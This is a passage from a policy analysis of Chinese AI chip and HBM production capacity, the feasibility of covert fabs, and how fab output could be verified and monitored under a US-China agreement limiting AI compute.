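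The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end levels and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of how many AI chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

While memory is the limit, a better yield at SMIC adds to the stockpile of dies without increasing the number of finished chips. That would change if CXMT expanded as planned, and analysts who now concentrate on HBM would then need to know SMIC's yield and how it divides its wafers. Huawei already competes for those wafers with Cambricon, another Chinese designer that relies on SMIC. Cambricon aims to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

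### Counting chips and counting computing power

Chip counts can mislead when the chips differ in computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Alibaba's AI chip sales to date at about 470,000 and Huawei's 910C count at 650,000. In H100-equivalents, Alibaba's chips come to 70,500 and Huawei's to about 499,000.

Forecasts for 2026 also disagree once converted to a common unit. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Ascends is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an IFP estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, the B300 being an upgraded Blackwell chip. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Part of the gap may come from the choice of measure, because the Ascend 950 compares worse with the B300 in the low-precision arithmetic prioritised in newer chips.

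Comparisons with Nvidia depend much less on these choices. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce under 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and 6% at the top of its range. McGuire's high case, with 2 million chips, gives about 4%.

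## Could a fab for AI chips be kept secret?

A state would have little chance of building a full-sized leading-edge fab in secret today. It would have a better chance with a small line, and an even better chance by misusing a fab that other governments already know about.

A small production line could matter because some proposed agreements set low limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several of these proposals, including one that would prohibit computing clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, about the speed of 10,000 H100s. The table shows how soon a line that starts only 1,000 wafers a month could make that many.

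| Process and chip | H100-equivalents a year | Time to make 10,000 | HBM stacks needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm family with EUV, Nvidia H100 | 460,000 | 8 days | 2.3 million |
| 7 nm with DUV, Huawei Ascend 910C | 74,000 to 147,000 | 25 to 50 days | 0.8 to 1.5 million |
| 12 nm with DUV, Nvidia V100 | 58,000 | About 2 months | 1.8 million |

These are rough figures for a line at full output, before packaging losses. They are based on an assumed 60% yield for the Nvidia chips and SMIC's reported yield of 20 to 40% for the Ascend. The V100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's computing performance.

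A state could try to make AI chips secretly by hiding an entire fab, lying about the purpose of a known fab, making undeclared chips in a declared fab, or running a small production line with an older process.

### A wholly hidden new fab

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. They also say that production is easy to monitor because so few companies supply the essential tools and parts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also think a covert chip supply chain "appears very difficult" to build, and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to expose one. Neither work includes a calculation to support its judgement, so the premises about size, complexity and suppliers each need testing.

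An ordinary large fab would probably be discovered because of its size. It has 40,000 m² of cleanroom, uses around 120 MW and takes thousands of people to build. If a minimal line needed 300 tools, and each took as much space and power as in a large fab with 2,000, the line would need 6,000 m² of cleanroom and 18 MW. The Belgian research centre imec develops leading-edge processes in about 12,000 m² of cleanroom. Many factories are as big as the minimal line, although the gas and water plants beside a fab would still be unusual. Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, but these may not reveal what it is for.

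Advanced chips are hard to make even for companies that work openly. Samsung has struggled with its 2 nm yield despite decades of experience and unrestricted access to tools. Engineers on a secret line would learn more slowly because they would process few wafers. The line would also need scarce specialists. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggest that verifiers keep track of them. Such people tend to know one another. China's EUV project gave its recruits false names, but TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that a former ASML engineer recognised old colleagues there.

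However, complexity is mainly an obstacle for newcomers. China, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea already have companies with working processes, and a secret line could copy these using some of the same staff. The argument that complexity makes a secret fab difficult is therefore weakest for the US and China, the two states most likely to be central to a compute agreement.

Memory makes a secret project harder even for them. A line making 1,000 wafers a month of Ascend dies would need 0.8 to 1.5 million HBM stacks a year, while Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. A large unexplained gap between the HBM a country makes and the HBM in its known chips would therefore be a strong warning sign.

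The best protection against a secret EUV line is that it would depend on a few suppliers. ASML sells only about 50 EUV scanners a year and knows who bought each one. This protection is much weaker at 7 nm, which SMIC reaches with DUV. If each 7 nm wafer needs 80 DUV exposures and a scanner completes 3,000 a day, a line that starts 1,000 wafers a month needs 80,000 exposures a month, and one scanner can provide 90,000. Even the five DUV machines that China reportedly produces each year could equip several small lines if the machines worked well enough.

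China's other toolmakers are advancing too. American Affairs describes two competing groups, one of thousands of companies affiliated with Huawei and the other of traditional toolmakers. Both are under pressure to get more of their tools into commercial production. As they succeed, foreign suppliers will know less about what Chinese fabs contain. Many people inside China will still know, but other governments will need human sources or intercepted messages to find out.

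Cheaper lithography could weaken ASML's position elsewhere. Canon sells nanoimprint machines, which press a pattern into the resist like a stamp, and says they cost much less than EUV scanners. In October 2025 the American start-up Substrate announced a machine that prints with X-rays from a particle accelerator. Neither company has yet shown that its machines can make advanced logic chips in volume. Even if scanners were free, a fab would not be small, because EUV accounts for only about an eighth of the equipment cost in the earlier example of a $20 billion fab, and the etchers, deposition tools and inspection machines would still need space, power and gases.

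The argument that a fab could not be kept secret therefore holds for a full-sized fab, whose size alone would probably expose it. For a small EUV line, the argument depends on ASML's records and will weaken if China's EUV programme succeeds. It is weakest for a small Chinese line at 7 nm, which would need no EUV scanner.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become more feasible as AI needs less computing power. They think hidden data centres will be the bigger problem by then, because a data centre can be smaller than any fab. That is true of a small cluster, such as a data centre for 10,000 H100s, which they estimate would need about 2,000 m² and 10 MW, less space and power than the minimal fab. But a leading-edge line would make 460,000 H100s in a year, and running them would take about 600 MW, over 30 times the power the line uses. Those chips would be easier to find than the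 fab unless the owner spread them over dozens of sites.

### A known fab with a false purpose

A fab whose owner says it makes memory or older logic could contain a line for AI chips. That line would need tools for the more advanced process, engineers who know that process, and a supply of HBM and packaging. As a precedent, some of the tools that SiEn and Pensun said were for older chips ended up on SMIC's 7 nm line.

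Such a fab could be large because nobody would have to hide the building. At 20,000 wafers a month, a 7 nm line could make enough dies for 1.5 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents a year. Those dies would need at least 15 million HBM stacks, more than seven times CXMT's forecast output for 2026, so a shortage of memory would keep actual production far lower.

Satellite images would be of little use in identifying an advanced fab that claims to make older chips, but its equipment could reveal it. Advanced processes build up far more layers than older ones, so the fab would have many more etchers and deposition tools than older chips require. Its sales could also raise suspicion if customers received far fewer older chips than a plant of that size should produce. An EUV scanner would be even clearer evidence.

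### Undeclared production in a declared fab

The owner of a declared fab already has the building, the tools and a working process. If the fab starts 40,000 wafers a month and uses 1% of them for undeclared H100-sized dies, it makes about 180,000 good undeclared dies a year at a 60% yield. This diversion hardly changes the fab's power and water use, its emissions or its appearance from above.

A false yield figure could hide even more. If the owner of a fab that starts 10,000 such wafers a month reported a yield of 60% but achieved 65%, it would have 380,000 undeclared dies a year without starting any extra wafers.

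Evidence would have to come from records, employees or the chips. Test results show how many dies worked, and packaging plants' records show how many they received. Only a teardown exposed the dies TSMC made for Huawei's intermediary, which shows how easily such dies can go unnoticed. Of the four cases, this is the one where detection depends most on inspectors having access to the fab.

### A small line on an older process

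An older process doesn't need EUV lithography, and its tools are more common. More people also have the necessary experience, because GlobalFoundries in the United States and UMC in Taiwan have 12 nm or 14 nm processes, as do the companies that make leading-edge chips. If the agreement covered only advanced nodes, the owner might not have to break the rules.

In a year, a line making 1,000 wafers a month would produce chips with the combined computing performance of about 58,000 H100s. They would cost more to run, because V100 servers use nearly three times as much power as H100 servers for the same performance. A year's output would draw about 200 MW, which would make the chips harder to hide than those from a leading-edge fab, although the line itself would be easier to hide. The chips would also need 1.8 million HBM stacks a year, which would be difficult to obtain unnoticed.

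A state could get more computing power by hiding existing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The older line would take more than 11 years to make that many. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million existing AI chips worldwide may have no traceable owner. In the first years of an agreement, hidden stocks are therefore a more likely source of secret computing power than a new fab.

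### The AI Futures Project's covert projects

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar assumption in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the US and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that controlling new chips is the easy part, because few factories make them and all are in the US, China or countries under their strong influence. The group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and concentrates on what a state could do with the rest.

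They estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. Their median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the US would later discover the project. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that a hidden project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

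Members of the team had different intuitions about this while writing the scenario, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They think further research could improve the estimates considerably.

The figures concern hidden chips, but they also matter for hidden fabs if chips wear out and need replacing. One reader commented that GPUs mostly fail after about five years and that a covert project would struggle without replacements. If so, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 100,000 new ones a year. A leading-edge line could supply them with about 220 wafers a month, and a 12 nm line with about 1,750. Five years is a rough guess, and a careful owner might keep chips running longer, but the need for replacements would give a long-running project a reason to want its own fab. The same reader thought espionage was over 70% likely to expose a covert project, though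 this was a personal judgement, not a result of the model.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow are the best-known cases of a state building a large plant in secret despite an international agreement. The world found out about both plants after construction had started but well before regular enrichment began.

| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | From about 2000 | From 2007, according to Iran; satellite images suggest earlier work |
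| Public exposure | August 2002, by an exiled opposition group | September 2009, by Iran and then by the US, Britain and France |
| Regular enrichment | April 2006, in the pilot plant | December 2011 |
| Time between exposure and enrichment | 44 months | 27 months |

The gap at Natanz was long partly because Iran suspended much of its enrichment work for over two years while it negotiated with European governments. Governments also knew more than the public. American intelligence had followed Fordow for several years before the announcement, but Iran wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant only days before.

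*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the older nuclear inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared plants because its designers had concentrated on declared ones. In each case, the weapons programme behind the plants was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Reporting rules were also weak, and when Natanz became public, Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a similar rule for fabs, a state could legally wait to declare a fab until the building was finished and most of its tools were in place.

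A fab differs from an enrichment plant in several ways, some of which make it harder to hide. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which probably use less than a megawatt. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. A fab needs far more power and has to make thousands of chips, which then need data centres. Baker adds that uranium processing has many more suppliers than advanced chipmaking.

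Other differences help someone who wants to hide a fab. Baker points out that enriching uranium for weapons scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Fluorinated gases are weak evidence of a fab because display factories emit them too. The world also has hundreds of ordinary fabs but few enrichment plants, so a fab whose owner lies about its purpose is harder to pick out.

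### How much warning a discovery gives

Warning time is the time between the discovery of a prohibited fab and its first useful output of chips:

warning time = remaining construction + remaining tool installation and testing + remaining ramp + production time

The fast estimate, for an experienced company copying a process it already runs, is 13 months for construction, 8 for tools, 12 for the ramp and 6 for production, from blank wafer to finished chip. The slow estimate is 24, 12, 24 and 8 months, respectively.

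| Discovery | Time to first chips | Time to chips at the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early: construction has just begun | 27 to 44 months | 39 to 68 months |
| Middle: the building is finished but has no tools | 14 to 20 months | 26 to 44 months |
| Late: the first production wafers have started | 6 to 8 months | 18 to 32 months |

The time to first chips excludes the ramp, the period when a fab's output is still rising, because the fab already produces some chips by then. The column that matters depends on the agreement's limit. If 10,000 H100s would violate it, the time to first chips is the better guide, because even a small line could make that many within days or weeks. If only millions would matter, governments have until the fab is close to full output to find it.

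Warning time should be counted from when a government understands what the building is for. At Guanlan, the public learned the building's purpose about three years after construction began. With the same delay, other governments would discover the purpose of a quickly built fab about nine months after it made its first chips. Intelligence services may find out sooner than the public, but they would also need time to confirm the finding and agree on a response.

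### Why converting a fab shortens the warning

All these estimates assume a new building. An existing fab can skip some of the stages:

| Starting point | What remains | Shortest warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Empty site | Construction, tools and production | 27 months |
| Finished but empty fab | Tools and production | 14 months |
| Fab already running a suitable process | Production | 6 months |
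| Stock of finished logic dies, with memory available | Packaging | 2 months |

A fab running an older process would fall between the second and third rows. It already has many of the tools it needs, but engineers would have to install the missing ones and test the new process.

A switch to AI chips would be hardest to detect at a fab that already makes both phone and AI chips. SMIC uses its 7 nm process for both, so it could switch wafers to existing Ascend designs without new tools or any construction that would alert other governments. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend to need no more than 20,000 of SMIC's 45,000 advanced wafers a month. Moving the other 25,000 to Ascend would supply dies for another 1.8 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents a year, though memory would again limit how many chips Huawei could finish.

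Closing fabs would help only if the closures were hard to reverse. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes shutting down particular fabs and using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that they stay shut. If the tools remained in place, engineers might need three to six months to requalify them, the time it takes to complete one or two test runs. Production would take another six months, giving nine months to a year of warning. Removing the tools would extend the warning to at least 14 months, and longer if the owner could not easily get them back.

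A reader of *AI 2040* suggested destroying the fabs, the most advanced EUV scanners and the equipment that makes them, and dispersing the engineers. The reader thought it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading AI systems again. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs, which would gain little advantage in a world with many legal data centres, might gain a great deal if the world had given up most of its computing power.

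## How fabs could be monitored under an agreement

Undeclared production in a declared fab leaves almost no trace outside the building, so an agreement on AI chips would need inspectors and instruments inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed legal draft of a treaty led by the US and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Under the draft's article on chip production, a technical body would track every new AI chip from fabrication until a declared data centre installs it. The draft leaves the methods to a future annex, but inspectors at nuclear plants and missile factories have already used many that would suit a fab.

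### One batch from blank wafer to data centre

Suppose a declared fab starts a batch of 25 wafers, each with room for 63 dies the size of the H100's. If 60% of the dies work and 97% of the packages succeed, honest accounts would contain these entries:

| Point in the chain | Entry in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Fab entrance | 25 blank wafers |
| After the last layer | 25 wafers with 1,575 candidate dies |
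| After the wafer test | 945 working dies and 630 rejects |
| Packaging plant entrance | 945 dies and 4,725 HBM stacks |
| After packaging | 917 H100s and 28 failures |
| Data centre | 917 H100s |

The owner would have to explain any gap between one line and the next, for example by producing the pieces of a broken wafer.

The government first declares the fab's location, processes and capacity. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors use floor area and the number of lithography machines to work out a fab's maximum output. On the earlier assumptions, one EUV scanner supports 3,000 wafer starts a month, so a fab that declared 13 scanners but had 14 could make about 1.4 million undeclared H100 dies a year. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made similar declarations, listing their capital ships and tonnage, and nearly all states now disclose where their nuclear energy facilities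 are.

Inspectors would then compare the building with its drawings, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They would walk through the cleanroom and the sub-fab and follow the overhead tracks that carry wafers. This would reveal an undeclared exit, a hidden production line or a link to a neighbouring building, such as the bridge between the two SMIC fabs. Inspectors would have to return often because owners keep changing the tools.

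Inspectors could check the owner's reports against suppliers' records. If a wafer supplier delivered 11,000 blanks in a month and the fab declared 10,000 starts, inspectors would ask about the other 1,000. Some would be test wafers, which every fab uses, so the agreement would need an allowance for them. Each chip design needs its own set of reticles, so a register of reticles could expose an undeclared design, though not extra copies of a declared one. Baker lists procurement monitoring among the methods of nuclear verification.

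Counting the wafers and dies is the central step, and it resembles the IAEA's checks on accounts of nuclear material. It is easier than the nuclear version because dies can be counted exactly, while uranium in a processing plant can be gas, powder or residue in pipes, which inspectors can measure only with some error. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month may hold 30,000 to 40,000 unfinished ones, but its software tracks every carrier, so inspectors can pick carriers at random and look inside. If a fab with 40,000 starts a month diverted 1% of its wafers, 400 wafers, or 16 batches, would go missing every month.

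A false yield figure is harder to catch, because no wafer goes missing. If the owner reports a 60% yield but achieves 65%, about 79 of the batch's 630 "rejects" actually work. Inspectors who retest 20 random rejects then have a 93% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.875²⁰). If the owner has removed the working ones, the pile is 79 dies short. Inspectors would need to keep rejects under seal until they see them destroyed, and would need test equipment they trust. The agreement would also have to define a working die, since companies differ in how they treat damaged ones.

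Monitored exits have a precedent in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched an American plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, much as a 3 nm fab makes both phone chips and AI chips. Inspectors there had to check only vehicles and containers large enough to hold a missile. An H100 die weighs about 1.5 grams, so the dies for 10,000 H100s weigh about 15 kg and would fit in a rucksack. A fab would therefore need sealed carriers, a single exit for wafers and dies, and searches of people leaving. Exit checks would catch dies that left by another route, but inspectors would usually discover missing dies from the count.

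Identity numbers let inspectors recognise a die after it has left the fab. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes an industry standard called the electronic chip ID. At the fab, a tester blows tiny fuses inside the die to record its batch, wafer and position on the wafer. An inspector can later read the number through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. Someone could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would mean opening the package and rebuilding part of the circuit. Finding a chip in a data centre with a number missing from the fab's register would be evidence of undeclared production, and two chips with the same number would be evidence of forgery. The IAEA uses numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material for a similar purpose.

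The draft treaty's rules for transferring AI chips apply when the dies leave for packaging. They require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for each transfer, and they allow inspectors to watch. At the packaging plant, inspectors can compare the dies with the HBM deliveries. If memory makers shipped 6,000 stacks for this batch instead of 4,725, the extra 1,275 would be enough for 255 hidden H100s. The 28 failed packages also stay in the accounts, because the draft treats broken chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

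The last entry is the data centre's register, which lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. Owners would update it every 90 days, and inspectors would check it against a sample of the chips. This would catch chips that went missing in transit or were swapped for older ones. The US already runs a comparable programme for exported arms, Blue Lantern, with checks before and after shipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on location, user and use that could be ready in about a year, and suggests that they could also serve future agreements.

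Supply-chain records are hardest to falsify when no single authority controls the companies that keep them. To hide a batch of Nvidia chips, someone would need matching false records at TSMC, a Korean memory maker and the data centre. In China, one government could control the logic fab, the memory fab and the packaging plant, and could make their records agree. Foreign inspectors there would have to rely more on their own counts and tests.

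### What the proposals require at the fab

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six would track chip production, but only three included fab inspections. One of the three is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025). The table compares it with the draft treaty and four other proposals, some of which were not among the eight.

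| Proposal | At the fab | After the chip leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Features built into chips that make later verification possible | Inspectors check the features and the accounts of chips |
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspections, upper limits on output, samples taken during production; possibly permanent monitoring | Tracking of each chip's location |
| Harack and colleagues | Inspections and production tracking | A registry of chip locations |
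| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring of logic, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly; production stops where tracking is not possible | Only declared data centres may hold more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Plan A, from the AI Futures Project | Auditors from both the US and China | New chips go only to licensed, monitored sites |
| Cankaya | TSMC publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records | Inspectors can later compare chips with the records |

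The proposals differ in how small a violation they could catch. An upper limit on output based on floor area and scanners would expose an undeclared production line but miss a diversion of 1%. The draft treaty's tracking could catch that diversion if its annex included counts like those for the batch of 25 wafers. Under the treaty, if monitoring fails, production must stop until the technical body accepts the arrangements. Plan A gives less detail about the fab. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would only need to tighten existing restrictions and let both sides take part in the audits.

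Inspectors who rely on features inside a chip must also know that the fab built those features correctly. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to tamper with a chip between design and production and finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

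Cankaya's proposal is the only one in the table that needs no agreement between states. It uses hashing, which turns a record into a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record. TSMC would hash each chip's number, then keep hashing the results in pairs until a single string remained. Publishing that string would commit TSMC to the whole list without revealing any of it. To prove later that one chip was on a list of a million, TSMC would need to disclose only about 20 of the intermediate strings. Web browsers already rely on the same method, which has been used to log more than 2.5 billion website certificates since 2013.

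The published string would show that nobody had changed the list since, which matters because insiders might tamper with it. In August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing 2 nm secrets. The string would not show that the list was complete or where any chip went. Cankaya considers an incomplete list far-fetched, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had a reason to want it. This argument is persuasive for chips made years ago, but less so for chips made once an agreement is expected, because an owner then has a motive to leave some out from the start. Cankaya also infers from industry practice that TSMC has these records, but the company has not confirmed it.

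### Trade secrets, consent and cost

Fab owners would object that inspectors could steal their process. Even a simple count is sensitive, because it reveals the yield, which customers and competitors would pay to know. SMIC has another reason to refuse, because a list of its tools could show which American machines reached it in breach of export rules and provide evidence for new sanctions.

An agreement could limit how much each side learns. Inspectors need to know how many wafers passed through an etcher but not which gases it used. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. For example, a neutral body could see the wafer counts and tell the two governments only whether they balance. The IAEA's visits to commercial centrifuge plants are a useful precedent, since the owners keep their machines' design secret. Baker adds that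 the US and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and concludes that secrecy concerns about AI would be manageable if engineers first develop secure inspection methods.

Friedman is less optimistic in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that no such system is truly "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the instruments and the inspectors, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. A skilled engineer could learn a good deal from walking through a rival's cleanroom, even if notebooks and cameras were banned. Neutral inspectors would reduce this risk, but they would need experience in fabs, and most people who have it have worked for one of the companies involved.

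Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as side issues. The concentration of production makes it hard to accept Astral Codex Ten's description of the relevant companies and factories as being in the US, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan makes most of the logic for leading AI chips, so an agreement without Taiwan's consent would miss most of what it was meant to count. South Korea and Japan have HBM fabs, and the Netherlands licenses ASML's exports. Friedman expects all four to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees.

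Countries would not all have to accept the same monitoring. The Netherlands could contribute ASML's delivery and service records without admitting inspectors to a fab. Taiwan would have to admit inspectors, and Chinese officials at a fab in Tainan would look like an assertion of Beijing's claim to the island. An arrangement like the IAEA's could avoid this problem, since the agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a member. Scher and colleagues expect that the US and China together could persuade nearly every state to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by using sanctions if necessary. Taiwan may still ask for a lot, because a limit on chip production would reduce the world's dependence on its fabs, and that dependence helps protect it.

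Cost is a weaker objection. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, while the leading logic, HBM and packaging plants are at perhaps 30 sites, including China's. If each site had 40 inspectors at $250,000 each a year, the total would be $300 million a year, or little more than 1% of TSMC's profit in the third quarter of 2026. Baker's rough estimate for data centres also puts the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear inspections. Lost production could cost more. A fab that sells 25,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each takes in $6 billion a year, so inspections that reduced its output by 1% would cost it $60 million a year. That is a good reason for inspectors to take most counts from the fab's own tracking system and enter the cleanroom only for spot checks.

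### A party that builds capacity and then leaves

A state could expand its fabs while following every rule, then withdraw from the agreement. Monitoring would not prevent this, but other governments would know how much capacity the state had. A fab with 40,000 wafer starts a month could make dies for 1.5 million H100s a month if it switched entirely to that chip and could get enough memory. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice. If a chip agreement had the same rule, a state could start making AI wafers on the day it gave notice, and inspections would end before the first chips were finished.

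An agreement could collapse, as past ones have. Astral Codex Ten notes that Russia and the US kept START and its successor for decades, but the arrangement broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. According to Friedman, the analysis behind Plan A gives its agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

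The best protection is to restrict chipmaking tools more tightly than chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while a fab can keep producing for decades. The draft treaty bars transfers of chipmaking equipment unless the technical body authorises them. An agreement could also cap each party's capacity, especially for HBM. If a party withdrew, suppliers could stop servicing its tools and delivering parts, which would gradually disable a fab that depends on ASML. This threat will deter China less as its own toolmakers improve.

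Scher and colleagues also want chips concentrated in a small number of known data centres, partly so that other states could disable them if a party broke out of the agreement. Plan A would also place some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia. Friedman warns that a false alarm could tempt a government to strike or seize such exposed sites first. The danger would be greater for fabs, because a strike on one could cut off supplies of phones, cars and medical equipment as well as AI chips.

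### Chips that already exist

Even perfect fab monitoring covers only chips made after it starts. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three problems: tracking new chips, preventing misuse of chips already being monitored, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as agreements have to cover ever smaller clusters.

The other two problems concern chips whose existence is known. If inspectors could not tell what a monitored data centre was doing, they could have its power cut off, and if they could not track a fab's output, the agreement could halt production there. Both remedies work whether the limit is 100,000 chips or 100, although enforcement costs more as the limit falls. Neither works on a data centre that nobody knows about. If every new chip enters monitoring, however, governments need to search for old ones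 only once, at the start.

A tally by Epoch AI indicates how large that search would be. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI linked far fewer chips to a location. Its catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the total, or about 3 million, though Epoch AI did not look for small sites.

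Governments could find more AI chips than an outside research group, because they can demand sales records and send inspectors. If they found 98.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's tally, the share Plan A assumes, about 300,000 would stay hidden. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of hidden chips is what matters, however small a share of the world's chips it becomes.

The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth holds at that rate, 60% of all the computing power ever sold will have been sold in the most recent 12 months (1 − 1/2.5). If fabs began keeping reliable records a year before an agreement, those records would cover more than half of the stock when it took effect. Each year of delay would multiply the untracked stock by 2.5. This growth is a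 strong argument for Cankaya's proposal, which could start while governments are still deciding whether to negotiate.

Old chips raise another difficulty, which Wasil and colleagues call "legacy hardware". New chips can be designed to report how they are used, but governments would have to retrofit existing chips or wait for them to wear out. The draft treaty instead gives parties 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists but many companies and universities.

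Koopmanschap and Barten show why small clusters are so hard to find:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above this power |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
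| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of other commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, but might miss even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if someone is. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is hundreds of times lower than what satellites can reliably find, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence services may be able to find smaller sites.

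The ranking also covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. If politics is considered, fab monitoring might fail before the search for hidden chips does, because it depends on the continuing consent of several governments. Any one of them could close its fabs to inspectors, whereas each state can search for hidden data centres with its own satellites and spies.

### The falling need for computing power

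The limits would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level falls by about a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a task that today needs 10,000 H100s, a cluster large enough for satellites to find, would need about 3,300 next year and 100 in just over four years, few enough to fit in one container.

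The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s would take about two years to complete. After three years of progress at the same rate, those chips could train an equally capable system in 27 days. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

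Monitoring fabs cannot slow this progress, because it comes from ideas rather than hardware. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which it describes as controversial and "normally a bad idea" but necessary. Plan A also tries to slow work on algorithms while letting the supply of chips grow. In the online discussion of the scenario, one contributor preferred heavy limits on the supply of chips and fewer on research, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Fabs would be far more important under that version, since the agreement would have to limit how many chips they made as well as record where the chips went.

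### Where governments and labs stand in December 2026

Neither the US nor China has announced negotiations on a compute agreement. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the White House's name does not mean the talks are about limiting superintelligence.

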